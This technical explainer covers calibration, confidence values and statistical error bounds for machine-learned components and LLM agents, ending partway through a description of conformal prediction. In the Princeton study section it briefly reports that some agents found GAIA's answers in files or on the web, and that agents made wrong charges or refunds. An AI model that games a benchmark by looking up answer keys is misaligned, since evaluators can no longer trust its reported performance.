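# Confidence, calibration and error bounds for AI components in systems that need guarantees

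## What it means to put a probabilistic component inside a system with guarantees

A probabilistic component of an engineered system usually produces the right output, but no rule determines in advance when it will be wrong. Most such components now come from machine learning. For example, a perception network in a car labels the shapes in a camera image, and a language model turns a scanned letter into a database record. These components work alongside older kinds of parts, such as databases, rule engines and flight controllers, which engineers build to meet stated requirements. The subject draws on statistics, software engineering and safety engineering, and its central problem is how much engineers can guarantee about the whole system when one of its parts is only probably right.

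A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training data. A deterministic component follows explicit rules and gives the same output for the same input. Many perception networks also return the same label each time they receive the same image, but they have no written rule against which someone could check the label. An agent is a learned component that works towards a goal over several steps, choosing actions such as a database query or a payment. Language models now serve as parts of larger programs, and *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns of cascading failure there, in which the program stores a weakly supported output or passes it to a tool, and later steps build on the error.

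Code that consumes an output usually treats it as a fact, partly because the variable that stores it holds only a single number or a yes or no, so any doubt that came with the estimate is lost. *Uncertain〈T〉* (Bornholt, Mytkowicz and McKinley, 2014) examined how smartphone apps use GPS. The phone's positioning interface supplied an error radius with each location, but of the 22 apps in the Windows Phone top 100 that used GPS, only Pizza Hut's acted on it. Ignoring the error can lead to wrong decisions. For example, if a program issues a ticket whenever measured speed exceeds 60 mph, and GPS is accurate to 4 metres, a driver doing 57 mph has a 32% chance of a ticket from random noise alone. Language models often don't supply even an error radius; *PPDL* (Mandel, Baudart and colleagues, 2026) notes that their outputs come with no clear measure of confidence.

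### Ten thousand invoices

Suppose a company buys a model that reads supplier invoices and extracts the payee, the amount and the due date. In tests it gets 99% of invoices right. The company connects it to the ledger, which posts 10,000 invoices a month without further checks. About 100 of those entries will be wrong, and nobody knows which. If the errors are independent, the chance of a month with no errors is about 2 in 10^44.

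The ledger still follows its own rules. Debits equal credits in every entry, and an auditor who reran the software would get the same balances. If the model misreads €1,480 as €1,840, the ledger posts a balanced entry for €1,840. Its guarantee covers what it does with the numbers it receives, but not whether those numbers match the paper document.

### The four parts of a guarantee

"99% accurate" is the result of a test. To turn it into something a finance director can rely on, someone has to write down four things:

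- the failure, for instance "the posted amount differs from the amount on the paper";
- a limit on the probability of that failure, per case, per run or per hour;
- a confidence level, which is the probability, over the luck of which test cases came up, that the testing procedure yields a correct limit;
- the assumptions under which all this holds.

A limit together with its assumptions is an error bound. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the limit and the confidence level in one line:

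$$P(\mathrm{err} \le \epsilon) > 1 - \delta$$

Here err is the true error probability, ε is the limit and 1 − δ is the confidence level. Say the company draws 2,000 of last year's invoices at random, checks them by hand and finds 20 wrong. The observed rate is 1%, but a somewhat worse model could have produced the same result by chance. If the true rate were above 1.5%, a sample this size would contain 20 or fewer errors less than 5% of the time. So the company can claim an error probability of at most 1.5% per invoice, at a confidence level of 95%, for invoices like last year's. It therefore has to plan for an average of up to 150 wrong entries a month.

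The 95% is the test's confidence level, and it stays the same for every invoice. It is easy to confuse with a confidence value, which is a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.97, that a component reports for an individual invoice as the probability that its output is right.

The usefulness of a failure rate depends on how the company defines failure. A wrong due date may only lead to a reminder letter, while a misplaced decimal point may cost a hundred times the bill. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that the definition should also cover unacceptable processes. By that standard, an agent fails if it posts the right amount after opening files it had no permission to read. Handing a case to a person when it lacks support for an answer counts as doing its job.

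An error probability depends on its unit. A 1% chance of error per invoice makes at least one error nearly certain in a large monthly run. Failure counts with no unit can mislead badly. Pan and colleagues found that California's records of self-driving test cars dropping out of autonomous mode rank manufacturers differently once the totals are adjusted for miles driven.

### "Never" and "rarely"

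Some guarantees contain no probability. For example, a proof can establish that a car travelling at up to 20 metres per second never hits a stationary obstacle, assuming that its brakes deliver at least 6 metres per second squared and that, by the time the car is 50 metres from the obstacle, the obstacle is on the controller's list and the car is braking. The proof is about a model of the world, so it applies to a real road only as far as the model fits. If a learned perception network maintains the list, the obstacle appears in time only with some probability. The theorem then gives a weaker but still useful guarantee that the probability of a collision is at most the probability that at least one of the assumptions fails.

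Bensalem and colleagues rank guarantees by strength. A deterministic guarantee excludes failure altogether, a probabilistic one excludes it with a stated probability, and a statistical one adds a confidence level because the probability is estimated from samples. They consider deterministic guarantees infeasible for learned components in an open environment, and they see no practical method for tight probabilistic ones. That leaves statistical guarantees that failures will be rare on data like the test data. These are weaker than the braking theorem, but the theorem relies on an assumption about the obstacle list, and when a learned network produces that list, the evidence for the assumption will be statistical.

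They also caution against requiring safety alone. A monitor (a component that watches the running system and can raise an alarm) could be so strict that every input triggers a warning, which would make the network behind it safe but nearly useless.

### Averages and kinds of case

The invoice reader's 1% error rate is an average over all invoices. Suppose 9,000 of the monthly 10,000 are printed and 1,000 are handwritten, and the reader gets 20 of the printed ones and 80 of the handwritten ones wrong. Its overall accuracy is still 99%, but a plumber who writes bills by hand can expect an error on about one in twelve of them.

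A case-by-case guarantee sets a separate limit for each kind of input. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for safety-relevant learned components, gives each component a contract in which the belief that it is safe depends on its operating situation, so the claim for one situation does not rely on its record in another. Separate limits require more data. The company's 2,000 test invoices include about 200 handwritten ones. If 16 of those are wrong, the observed error rate is 8%, but the limit at 95% confidence is about 12%. Narrower categories contain fewer examples, which loosens the limits further. Counting cannot give an error rate for a single invoice, because each invoice is either right or wrong and a rate can only be measured over a group.

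Averages hide how severe failures are, as well as how unevenly they are spread. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) deliberately leaves safety out of its overall score for agents, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still have a good average score.

### Calibration, exchangeable data and dependent errors

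Calibration is agreement between confidence values and how often outputs are right. An invoice reader is calibrated if it correctly reads 80% of the invoices to which it attaches a confidence of 0.8, and the same match holds at other values. Reliability is how often the system does what people require of it. Usage varies, and Rabanser and colleagues count calibration as one ingredient of reliability, but a system can have either without the other. A reader that is right 60% of the time and always reports 0.6 is calibrated but too unreliable for accounting. A reader that is right 99% of the time and always reports 1.0 is far more reliable, but its confidence values give no warning of the 1% it gets wrong.

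Calibration isn't enough to find those entries either. A reader that attaches 0.99 to every invoice is calibrated if 99% of its readings are right, but its confidence values don't show which invoices to check. That requires discrimination, the degree to which confidence values separate right outputs from wrong ones. Calibration and discrimination are measured separately, and Pan and colleagues ask for both measures wherever a confidence threshold decides whether a system acts or passes the case to a person.

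"Data like the test data" means, more exactly, data that are exchangeable with the test data. Data are exchangeable when their order carries no information, so the next case is statistically like the earlier ones. If someone shuffled the tested invoices together with next month's, nobody should be able to tell from the contents which set each invoice came from. A change in tax rules or a new supplier with an unfamiliar layout breaks exchangeability.

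*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) shows how completely order can matter, using the example of a program whose only defect is that it mishandles 29 February. If the program starts on 1 March 2016, it will have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020. A statistician who treated those hours as exchangeable with the next ones would have great confidence in the program, but it would fail the next day. The paper is about conventional software, but a learned component is in the same position when it meets a seasonal change for the first time.

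Errors are dependent when one makes another more or less likely. Dependence doesn't change the average number of errors, but it can change how much the number varies from month to month. If each of the 10,000 invoices has an independent 1% chance of a wrong entry, almost every month brings between 70 and 130 wrong entries. Suppose instead that the invoices come from 100 suppliers with 100 invoices each, and that the reader gets each supplier's layout either entirely right or, with probability 1%, entirely wrong. The average is still 100 wrong entries a month, but more than a third of months have none and about a quarter have 200 or more.

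Dependence between components does more damage, because it undermines checking. Suppose a second reader, also 99% accurate, processes every invoice, and the ledger rejects any entry on which the two disagree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about one invoice in 10,000. If both misread the same smudged scans in the same way, all 100 wrong entries in 10,000 still go through. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes this problem in language-model agents, where three safety layers that share one underlying model do not fail independently. Its error bound therefore includes the probability that two layers fail together, which engineers can estimate from paired runs. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying component reliabilities unless evidence supports independence. Where perception failures may coincide with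 failures in other parts of the system, Bensalem and colleagues prefer a claim about the current input to a claim about all possible next inputs, because the overall failure rate does not show whether the failures coincide.

### Failure budgets

Safety engineers decide how often a system may fail in a given way, then divide that allowance, called the failure budget, among the possible causes. Civil aviation regulators used a deliberately rough division. They accepted one serious accident from system failures per ten million flight hours, assumed about 100 conditions could cause one, and gave each condition a hundredth of the allowance. The US Federal Aviation Administration still sets allowances by severity, and its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) limits a catastrophic condition to about one occurrence per billion flight hours.

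Dividing a failure budget among parts so that their shares add up to the total is safe even when failures are dependent, because the probability that at least one part fails is never more than the sum of the parts' probabilities. But multiplying two small probabilities to show that a main system and its backup will hardly ever fail together is dangerous, because it assumes the failures are independent. The FAA guidance calls for specific studies of whether they are independent in practice.

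*CENTRY* (2026) applies the additive method to AI risk. It splits a total allowed failure probability δ equally over three components and T time steps, so each component gets δ/(3T) at each step. With δ at 1% and 100 steps, that share is one in 30,000. The predicted failure probability must stay below the share by a margin equal to the calibration error. A predictor whose calibration error is larger than one in 30,000 therefore can't qualify even if it predicts a failure probability of zero, which is a severe demand on a learned component.

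This bookkeeping needs a failure rate for each part. Hardware has one, since metal fatigues and corrodes in ways that engineers have measured for decades. Whether software has one is disputed. Daniels and Tudor quote the aviation software standard DO-178C, under which developing software to a given level of rigour "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". Their opponents reply that a program fails every time it receives certain inputs, but nobody knows when those inputs will arrive, so probability still applies. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts such statistics. Aviation mostly avoids the question. Where exhaustive testing is impossible, the FAA lets manufacturers rely on a disciplined development process in which they validate the requirements and then verify the design against them.

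A learned component fits badly into both arrangements. It fails often enough to measure, but the measured rate applies to a particular mix of inputs and changes when the mix does. It also has no complete written specification for a development process to verify, which is why Bensalem and colleagues think ultra-high reliability is possible for conventional software but unlikely for machine learning models.

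Suppose the invoice company tolerates 20 wrong entries a month and reserves 10 of them for mistakes by staff and suppliers. That leaves the invoice reader an allowance of 10 errors in 10,000, a tenth of its actual error rate. Sending every handwritten invoice to a clerk would prevent most of its errors, but it would still make 20 on the printed ones, twice its allowance. To meet the budget without a better model, the company has to pick out the doubtful printed invoices, so it needs a confidence value for each one.

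## How a model produces a confidence value and how its accuracy is measured

The invoice company could get a confidence value for each invoice by using numbers the model already computes, asking the model for a percentage, running it repeatedly, inspecting its internal workings or training several models. These methods differ in how much computation they need and which errors they miss.

### Output probabilities

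A classifier, such as a network that labels camera images, computes a score $z_i$ for each possible label. The softmax formula turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The largest of these numbers is the usual confidence value. It requires no extra computation, but the formula does not ensure that it matches how often the label is right. Any set of scores produces numbers that add up to 1, even when the image shows something for which the network has no label.

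A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole output. This is the probability of that exact wording, which can differ a lot from the probability that the content is right. Suppose an invoice clearly says 1,480 euros, and the model writes "€1,480" with probability 0.5, "EUR 1480" with probability 0.3 and "1480 euros" with probability 0.2. The most likely output gets a confidence value of only 0.5, even though all three give the correct amount. Longer outputs also tend to get lower values, since 200 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each give a product of about 0.13. Averaging over the tokens removes the effect of length, but then one doubtful digit can barely lower the value if the model is confident about the many other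 tokens.

Token probability is a weak signal of whether an agent will succeed. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared ways of predicting whether an agent would complete its task and found that overall token probability was the worst at separating successes from failures. Many commercial interfaces also don't expose token probabilities.

### A stated percentage

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, on a scale from 0 to 100. This works through any interface and requires only one more short output. But the reply is generated text, and ordinary training does little to make the stated number match how often the model is right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, asked ten fairly small language models to estimate their chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly before they answered it. The correlation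 between the stated number and the real chance was 0.04, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

Larger models do better, but their stated percentages are usually too high. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes this partly to asking for the percentage after the agent has committed to an action, which it then tends to justify. Percentages stated partway through a long task can be further off. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), a web-browsing agent that succeeded 31% of the time stated an average confidence of 77% at the halfway point.

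### Agreement among repeated samples

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. The company could run the reader ten times on one invoice and use the share of runs that agree as the confidence value. It has to compare the answers by meaning, so that "€1,480" and "1480 euros" count as the same. A few lines of code can do this for amounts. For free text, engineers typically use another model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, and that model's mistakes affect the confidence value.

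Ten samples take about ten times as much compute as one. They also can't reveal an error that the model repeats in every sample. If the reader always takes the total before the discount, all ten runs will return the same wrong amount.

### Probes of internal states

A network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. A probe is a small formula that turns activations into a confidence value. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Engineers fit the weights on examples where they know whether the model was right. A probe takes very little computation to run, but it requires labelled data and access to the model's internals.

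Yax and colleagues trained such probes, along with a small set of extra weights inside each model, to predict the model's accuracy. A model could not answer questions with the extra weights switched on, so a system would have to process each question twice, once to predict accuracy and once to answer. On topics left out of training, the average correlation between predicted and true accuracy rose to 0.73.

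They then examined what the probes had learned. On arithmetic, where the test topics resembled the training topics, one model's confidence values had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy. On medical questions, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy but 0.94 with consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured a single option. The probe had largely become a substitute for repeated sampling that took less computation, and it likewise gave high confidence to many questions on which the model reliably chose the same wrong option. A probe trained on the company's usual invoices could therefore work well on them and still miss repeated errors on a new supplier's layout.

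Probing looks like the most informative method where engineers can use it. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, a method that used internal states gave the best predictions in all nine combinations of model and environment.

### Ensembles and the two kinds of uncertainty

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately, for instance from different random starting weights. The average of their output probabilities is the confidence value. Five networks take five times as much computation to train and run as one, which is often acceptable for a small perception network but rarely for a large language model.

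The networks' disagreement also helps show why an answer is uncertain. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the input. If an invoice gives the due date only as 03/04/2026, it could mean 3 April or 4 March, and a better-trained reader still could not tell which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as when the reader has never seen a supplier's layout. In the usual distinction, described in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), more training data reduces epistemic uncertainty but generally not aleatoric uncertainty.

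A single probability can't distinguish them, but an ensemble can, using entropy. Entropy, written H, measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible answers. It is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 1 bit when two answers have half each. If $p_m$ is the output of network m and $\bar p$ is the average over M networks, then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m) + \text{disagreement}$$

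With the ambiguous date, every network gives each reading a probability of 0.5. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, and none of it comes from disagreement between the networks. With the unfamiliar layout, half the networks might be certain of one reading and half of the other. The average probability of each reading is again 0.5, so the total is still 1 bit, but all of it comes from disagreement. The company should ask the supplier about the date. For the layout, it should label some examples and retrain the networks.

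The distinction depends on what information the model receives. If the input shows that the supplier is in Chicago, the date is much less ambiguous. Disagreement between networks underestimates epistemic uncertainty when they all have the same gap in their training data, because they may then agree on a wrong answer. Even models from different companies make overlapping errors. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models from six companies the same 41 questions about a folder of finance documents. Independent errors would give a correlation of about 0 between two models' right and wrong answers, but the average was 0.43 under the original grading and 0.21 under a provisional regrading.

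### Calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC

To measure calibration, engineers put outputs with similar confidence values into groups called bins. In each bin they compare the average confidence value with the share of outputs that were right. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar y_b - \bar c_b\right|$$

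Here N is the total number of outputs, and bin b holds $n_b$ of them, with average confidence $\bar c_b$ and accuracy $\bar y_b$. Suppose the invoice reader gives ten invoices a confidence value of 0.9 and gets seven right, and gives ten others 0.6 and gets six right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0. Each bin holds half the invoices, so the calibration error is 0.1.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence value and the outcome, which is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. In the example it is 0.245. It splits into three parts:

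$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar c_b-\bar y_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar y_b-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \bar y(1-\bar y)$$

The split is exact when all outputs in a bin have the same confidence value. "Reliability" is the traditional name for the squared calibration error, so a small value is good. Resolution measures how much the accuracy of the bins differs from the overall accuracy $\bar y$, and a large value is good. The last term depends only on how often the model is right. In the example, reliability is 0.02, resolution is 0.0025 and the last term is 0.2275. Because the resolution is so small, the confidence values are of little use for identifying which invoices are wrong.

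AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher confidence value than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The example has 13 right and 7 wrong invoices, giving 91 right-wrong pairs. The right invoice has the higher value in 28 pairs and ties in 45, so AUROC is 50.5/91, or about 0.55.

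Suppose the reader reports a confidence of 0.65, its average accuracy, for every invoice. The table compares this with the original values and with a correction that replaces each 0.9 with 0.7.

| Confidence values | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as reported | 0.1 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 and 0.6, after correction | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |
| 0.65 for every invoice | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.5 |

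The constant value has a better Brier score than the original values but is useless for choosing which invoices a clerk should check.

Calibration error also depends on the width of the bins. Suppose an invoice reader is right on seven of ten invoices at confidence 0.9 and eight of ten at 0.6. With a separate bin for each confidence value, the calibration error is 0.2. With one bin for all twenty invoices, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the calibration error is 0. Very narrow bins can make a calibrated reader appear miscalibrated. If such a reader reports values close to 0.9 and each invoice has its own bin, the gap is about 0.1 for every right output and about 0.9 for every wrong one, which gives an apparent calibration error of about 0.18. A published calibration error therefore means little without the number of bins and the number of cases in each.

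### Correction after training

Engineers can often correct poor calibration without retraining the model. They compare its confidence values with outcomes on held-out data, then fit a formula that maps the old values to better calibrated ones.

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's scores by one number, the temperature, before applying the softmax formula. With two possible answers, a temperature of 2 lowers a probability of 0.9 to 0.75. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with an adjustable slope and offset, so it can also shift all the values up or down. Isotonic regression can fit any staircase-shaped curve that never goes down. This lets it correct more irregular errors, but it needs more data and can mistake chance patterns in a small sample for real ones.

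These methods don't reverse the order of two outputs when applied to a single confidence value, so they do little or nothing for discrimination. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, tested temperature scaling on agents answering GPQA, a set of hard science questions. With confidence based on the token probabilities of the agent's last step, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 0.424 to 0.139, while AUROC went from 0.614 to 0.610.

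Better discrimination requires more information. Zhang and colleagues also trained a simple formula on 48 features of the agent's whole run, such as how its token probabilities changed from step to step. This raised AUROC on GPQA to 0.706. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the formula's confidence values were nearly right on average, with a calibration error of 0.031, but they separated successes from failures poorly, with an AUROC of 0.644.

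### What reinforcement learning does to calibration

Developers improve language models' reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program scores them and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In mathematics and programming, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues concluded in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) that such rewards often degrade calibration because they don't penalise guessing.

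Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked this effect in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* by training Qwen3-8B, an open language model, with a right-or-wrong reward and testing it on competition mathematics. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy also improved, but the part of its calibration error due to overconfidence grew from 0.312 to 0.362. They explain that a model can earn the full reward by putting all its probability on one right solution, and that this certainty can carry over to similar questions it gets wrong. Such training may also make repeated sampling less useful, since *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that it can concentrate most of the probability on a single output.

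Damani and colleagues changed the reward. Their method, RLCR, has the model state a confidence value q with each answer and subtracts a Brier penalty:

$$\text{reward} = y - (q-y)^2$$

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and it is then p². An honest confidence value therefore earns the most, and so does a more accurate answer. Both terms are necessary. With the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) likewise warns that training on a scoring rule alone may improve calibration at the expense of accuracy.

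Researchers disagree about whether the combined reward can improve calibration without reducing accuracy. Damani and colleagues report that RLCR improves both. Ma and colleagues found that it improved calibration but gave noticeably lower accuracy than the right-or-wrong reward. They prove that, if a model tends to be more confident in its right answers, the two aims conflict while the model is overconfident, because making right answers more likely also raises confidence, whereas better calibration requires lower confidence. The two positions are compatible, because the proof behind RLCR is about which model would earn the highest reward, while the conflict arises during training towards that model.

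One remedy is to train the solution and the stated confidence separately. The solution tokens are rewarded for being right, and the confidence tokens are rewarded for matching the accuracy of both the answer and a group of attempts at the same question. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this reduced Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128, with about the same accuracy as training that rewards only correctness.

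### The Princeton study of agents

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton made the broadest comparison of these properties in agents. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA's tasks require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning, and the researchers used the 165 tasks in its validation set. Tau-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent looks up bookings, changes them and issues refunds. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. Every agent attempted every task five times, with output randomness set to zero where the interface allowed it.

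The study uses twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What it measures | How |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same types of action, same order of actions, similar use of resources | Repeat each task five times |
| Robustness | Accuracy despite tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Divide accuracy under the changes by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Ask the agent for its confidence after the task |
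| Safety | Share of tasks without rule violations, severity of violations | Have a language model examine the record of the run |

After each task, the researchers showed the agent its full history and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, reminding it to consider errors, ambiguities and unverified information. They chose this method because it is the only one available to ordinary users of the leading commercial models. They subtracted the calibration error from 1, and did the same with the Brier score, so that higher is better on every measure.

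Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models were generally the best calibrated. Discrimination improved modestly on tau-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated and got worse in some of the newest models. The researchers also checked how accurate each agent would be if it kept only its most confident results. On tau-bench, most models were no more accurate this way than if they had kept results at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better.

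The scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* show that discrimination has little to do with accuracy. The most accurate of the 15 agents succeeds on 80.0% of tasks and has an AUROC of 0.54, while the least accurate succeeds on 16.7% and has an AUROC of 0.57. The highest AUROC is 0.75.

Some of the progress in calibration may come from higher accuracy alone. An agent that always reports 85% confidence has a calibration error of 0.68 when it succeeds 17% of the time and 0.05 when it succeeds 80% of the time. Ma and colleagues warn about this effect in training. Higher accuracy can't explain all of the progress, since the agent with the best calibration score on the tracker, 0.93, is less accurate than one with a calibration score of 0.80.

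Run-to-run consistency stayed low. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Over five attempts, five successes or five failures score 1, but four successes and one failure score 0.36. The 15 agents' average scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent that split four to one on a quarter of the tasks and had the same outcome every time on the rest would average 0.84. Agents mostly used the same types of action from run to run but varied their order. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to solve a task.

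Most agents were robust to tool failures and changed data formats, but several lost accuracy when someone reworded the instructions. Newer models broke fewer safety rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Overall reliability, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness, rose slightly over the 24 months, much less than accuracy did.

The final version of the study also corrected a formula that had given a consistency of zero to any task without a unanimous outcome. Some agents had been able to find GAIA's answers in a file or on the web, and the researchers blocked access to them. Errors in a benchmark's answer key matter for calibration in particular, because an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Calibration scores were better on the 26 checked tasks than on the original 50.

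Rabanser and colleagues list several limits. Their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and they ran each with only one program for giving the model its tools, so other programs could produce different results. A language model judged the safety of each run and may have erred. Setting randomness to zero may overstate how consistent agents are in practice. The small size of tau-bench is a further weakness, because an agent that succeeds on 80% of the 26 tasks fails on only about five, which is very few for measuring how well its confidence separates failures from successes. The results also don't show how well probes or repeated sampling would have worked on the same tasks.

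Reliability needs separate study unless models become capable enough to be perfectly accurate. A model that is always right is perfectly consistent, and it can report 100% confidence every time and be calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues accept that such a model would be reliable, but say that agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks and that new benchmarks get harder as models improve. Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can differ in ways that matter. If one always fails on the same recognisable tasks, engineers can send those tasks elsewhere, but they can't do that with an agent whose failures change from run to run. Even high accuracy can be insufficient, as with the invoice company's reader, which is 99% accurate and still exceeds its failure budget.

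### Results for newer models

The Princeton results stop at GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Smaller studies of some later models find large differences between them. In Sánchez's test, each model answered the 41 questions three times with only the relevant documents in the folder. GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 answers a confidence of at least 90%, with an average of 98.5%, and got 83% right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated at the top of the scale, where its confidence averaged 94.5% and it was right 95% of the time. It was right on only 65% of the answers it rated in the 80s, so its less confident answers were more likely to be wrong. The test is small, and the automatic grader rejected some right answers because of their format, which makes models look more overconfident than they are.

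*AgentTime* (2026) had agents estimate their own scores on programming tasks whose tests they couldn't see. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. For example, it estimated 86% on runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. Opus 4.7 was also underconfident on GAIA in the Princeton study.

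Smaller models tend to have larger calibration errors. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2 overestimated its chance by 13 to 15 points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. Discrimination also varies widely. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models that judged their own progress in tasks with a physical or simulated body, and AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.93 depending on the model and the kind of judgment.

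These differences make it risky to reuse one model's correction on the next. If a company subtracted 20 points from Opus 4.8's estimates and kept doing so after switching to Opus 5, the correction would push estimates that were already too low even lower. Each new version needs its own check against held-out data.

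## Turning confidence values into error bounds with held-out data

Good calibration on a sample is not an error bound, because a bound has to allow for the sample containing unusually few errors by chance. Suppose the invoice reader gives 300 held-out invoices a confidence value of at least 0.99 and reads all of them correctly. Its high confidence values look well calibrated, and the company may want to post such invoices unchecked. But a reader that got one in 200 such invoices wrong would still read all 300 correctly 22% of the time.

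### Counting failures

The simplest bound comes from counting. Engineers run N held-out cases and observe k failures. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound, $p_U$, is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly δ:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{N-i}=\delta$$

With no failures, this reduces to $(1-p_U)^N=\delta$. For 300 cases and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1%, so the company can claim with 95% confidence that the reader gets at most about 1% of its high-confidence invoices wrong. One failure in the 300 would raise the bound to 1.6%, and three would raise it to 2.6%. For zero failures at 95% confidence, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases, which is why testing alone can't establish very small failure rates.

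The bound is too low only if the sample contains unusually few failures, and the formula limits the probability of that to δ. This guarantee holds for every sample size and true failure rate, as long as the cases are independent draws from the population that the system will meet. Approximations such as the popular Wilson interval can lack it. For 0 failures in 300, the one-sided Wilson limit is 0.89%. If the true rate is 0.9%, a sample of 300 contains no failures 6.6% of the time, so the limit is wrong more often than the allowed 5%. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) needs limits on how often a perception component reports each possible observation, and it uses Clopper-Pearson intervals because they have this guarantee, although they are wider. Its intervals are two-sided, with half of δ on each side, which gives an upper limit of 1.2% for 0 failures in 300.

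Showing that a component meets a strict requirement takes test results that are clearly better than the requirement. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) works through the example of a car component that detects stop signs. The component fails if it reports high confidence that there is no stop sign when there is one. The target is a failure rate of at most 0.2%, at a confidence level of 99.99%. On 100,000 test images of stop signs, a component with a true failure rate of exactly 0.2% would miss 200 on average. To support the claim, the component has to miss fewer than 149.

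The same arithmetic limits the catch rate that can be claimed for a monitor. If a monitor catches 85 of 200 such failures, its observed catch rate is 42.5%, but Kläs and colleagues give a lower bound of only about 30% at 99.99% confidence. The gap is wide because the relevant sample is only the 200 failures, although the test used 100,000 images.

All of this requires cases that the developers did not use to build the component, that represent the cases it will handle, and that have correct labels. The last condition often fails. A person who overlooks a half-hidden stop sign may label the image "no sign", and the component is likely to miss the same sign. Kläs and colleagues therefore assume the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a failure. The true failure rate is then at most the measured rate plus the share of wrong labels. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, the component is allowed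 to miss fewer than 64 signs instead of 149.

### Split conformal prediction

Counting gives a single error rate for a whole group of cases. Conformal prediction uses held-out data to give each new case a set of possible answers, and it guarantees how often these sets contain the right one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that it works with any trained model. In the most common version, split conformal prediction, engineers keep the held-out data separate from the training data. For the due dates on invoices, they would proceed as follows:

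1. Choose a score that is high when the model considers an answer unlikely, such as 1 minus the probability that the reader gives to a date.
2. Compute the score of the correct date on each of N held-out invoices, and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
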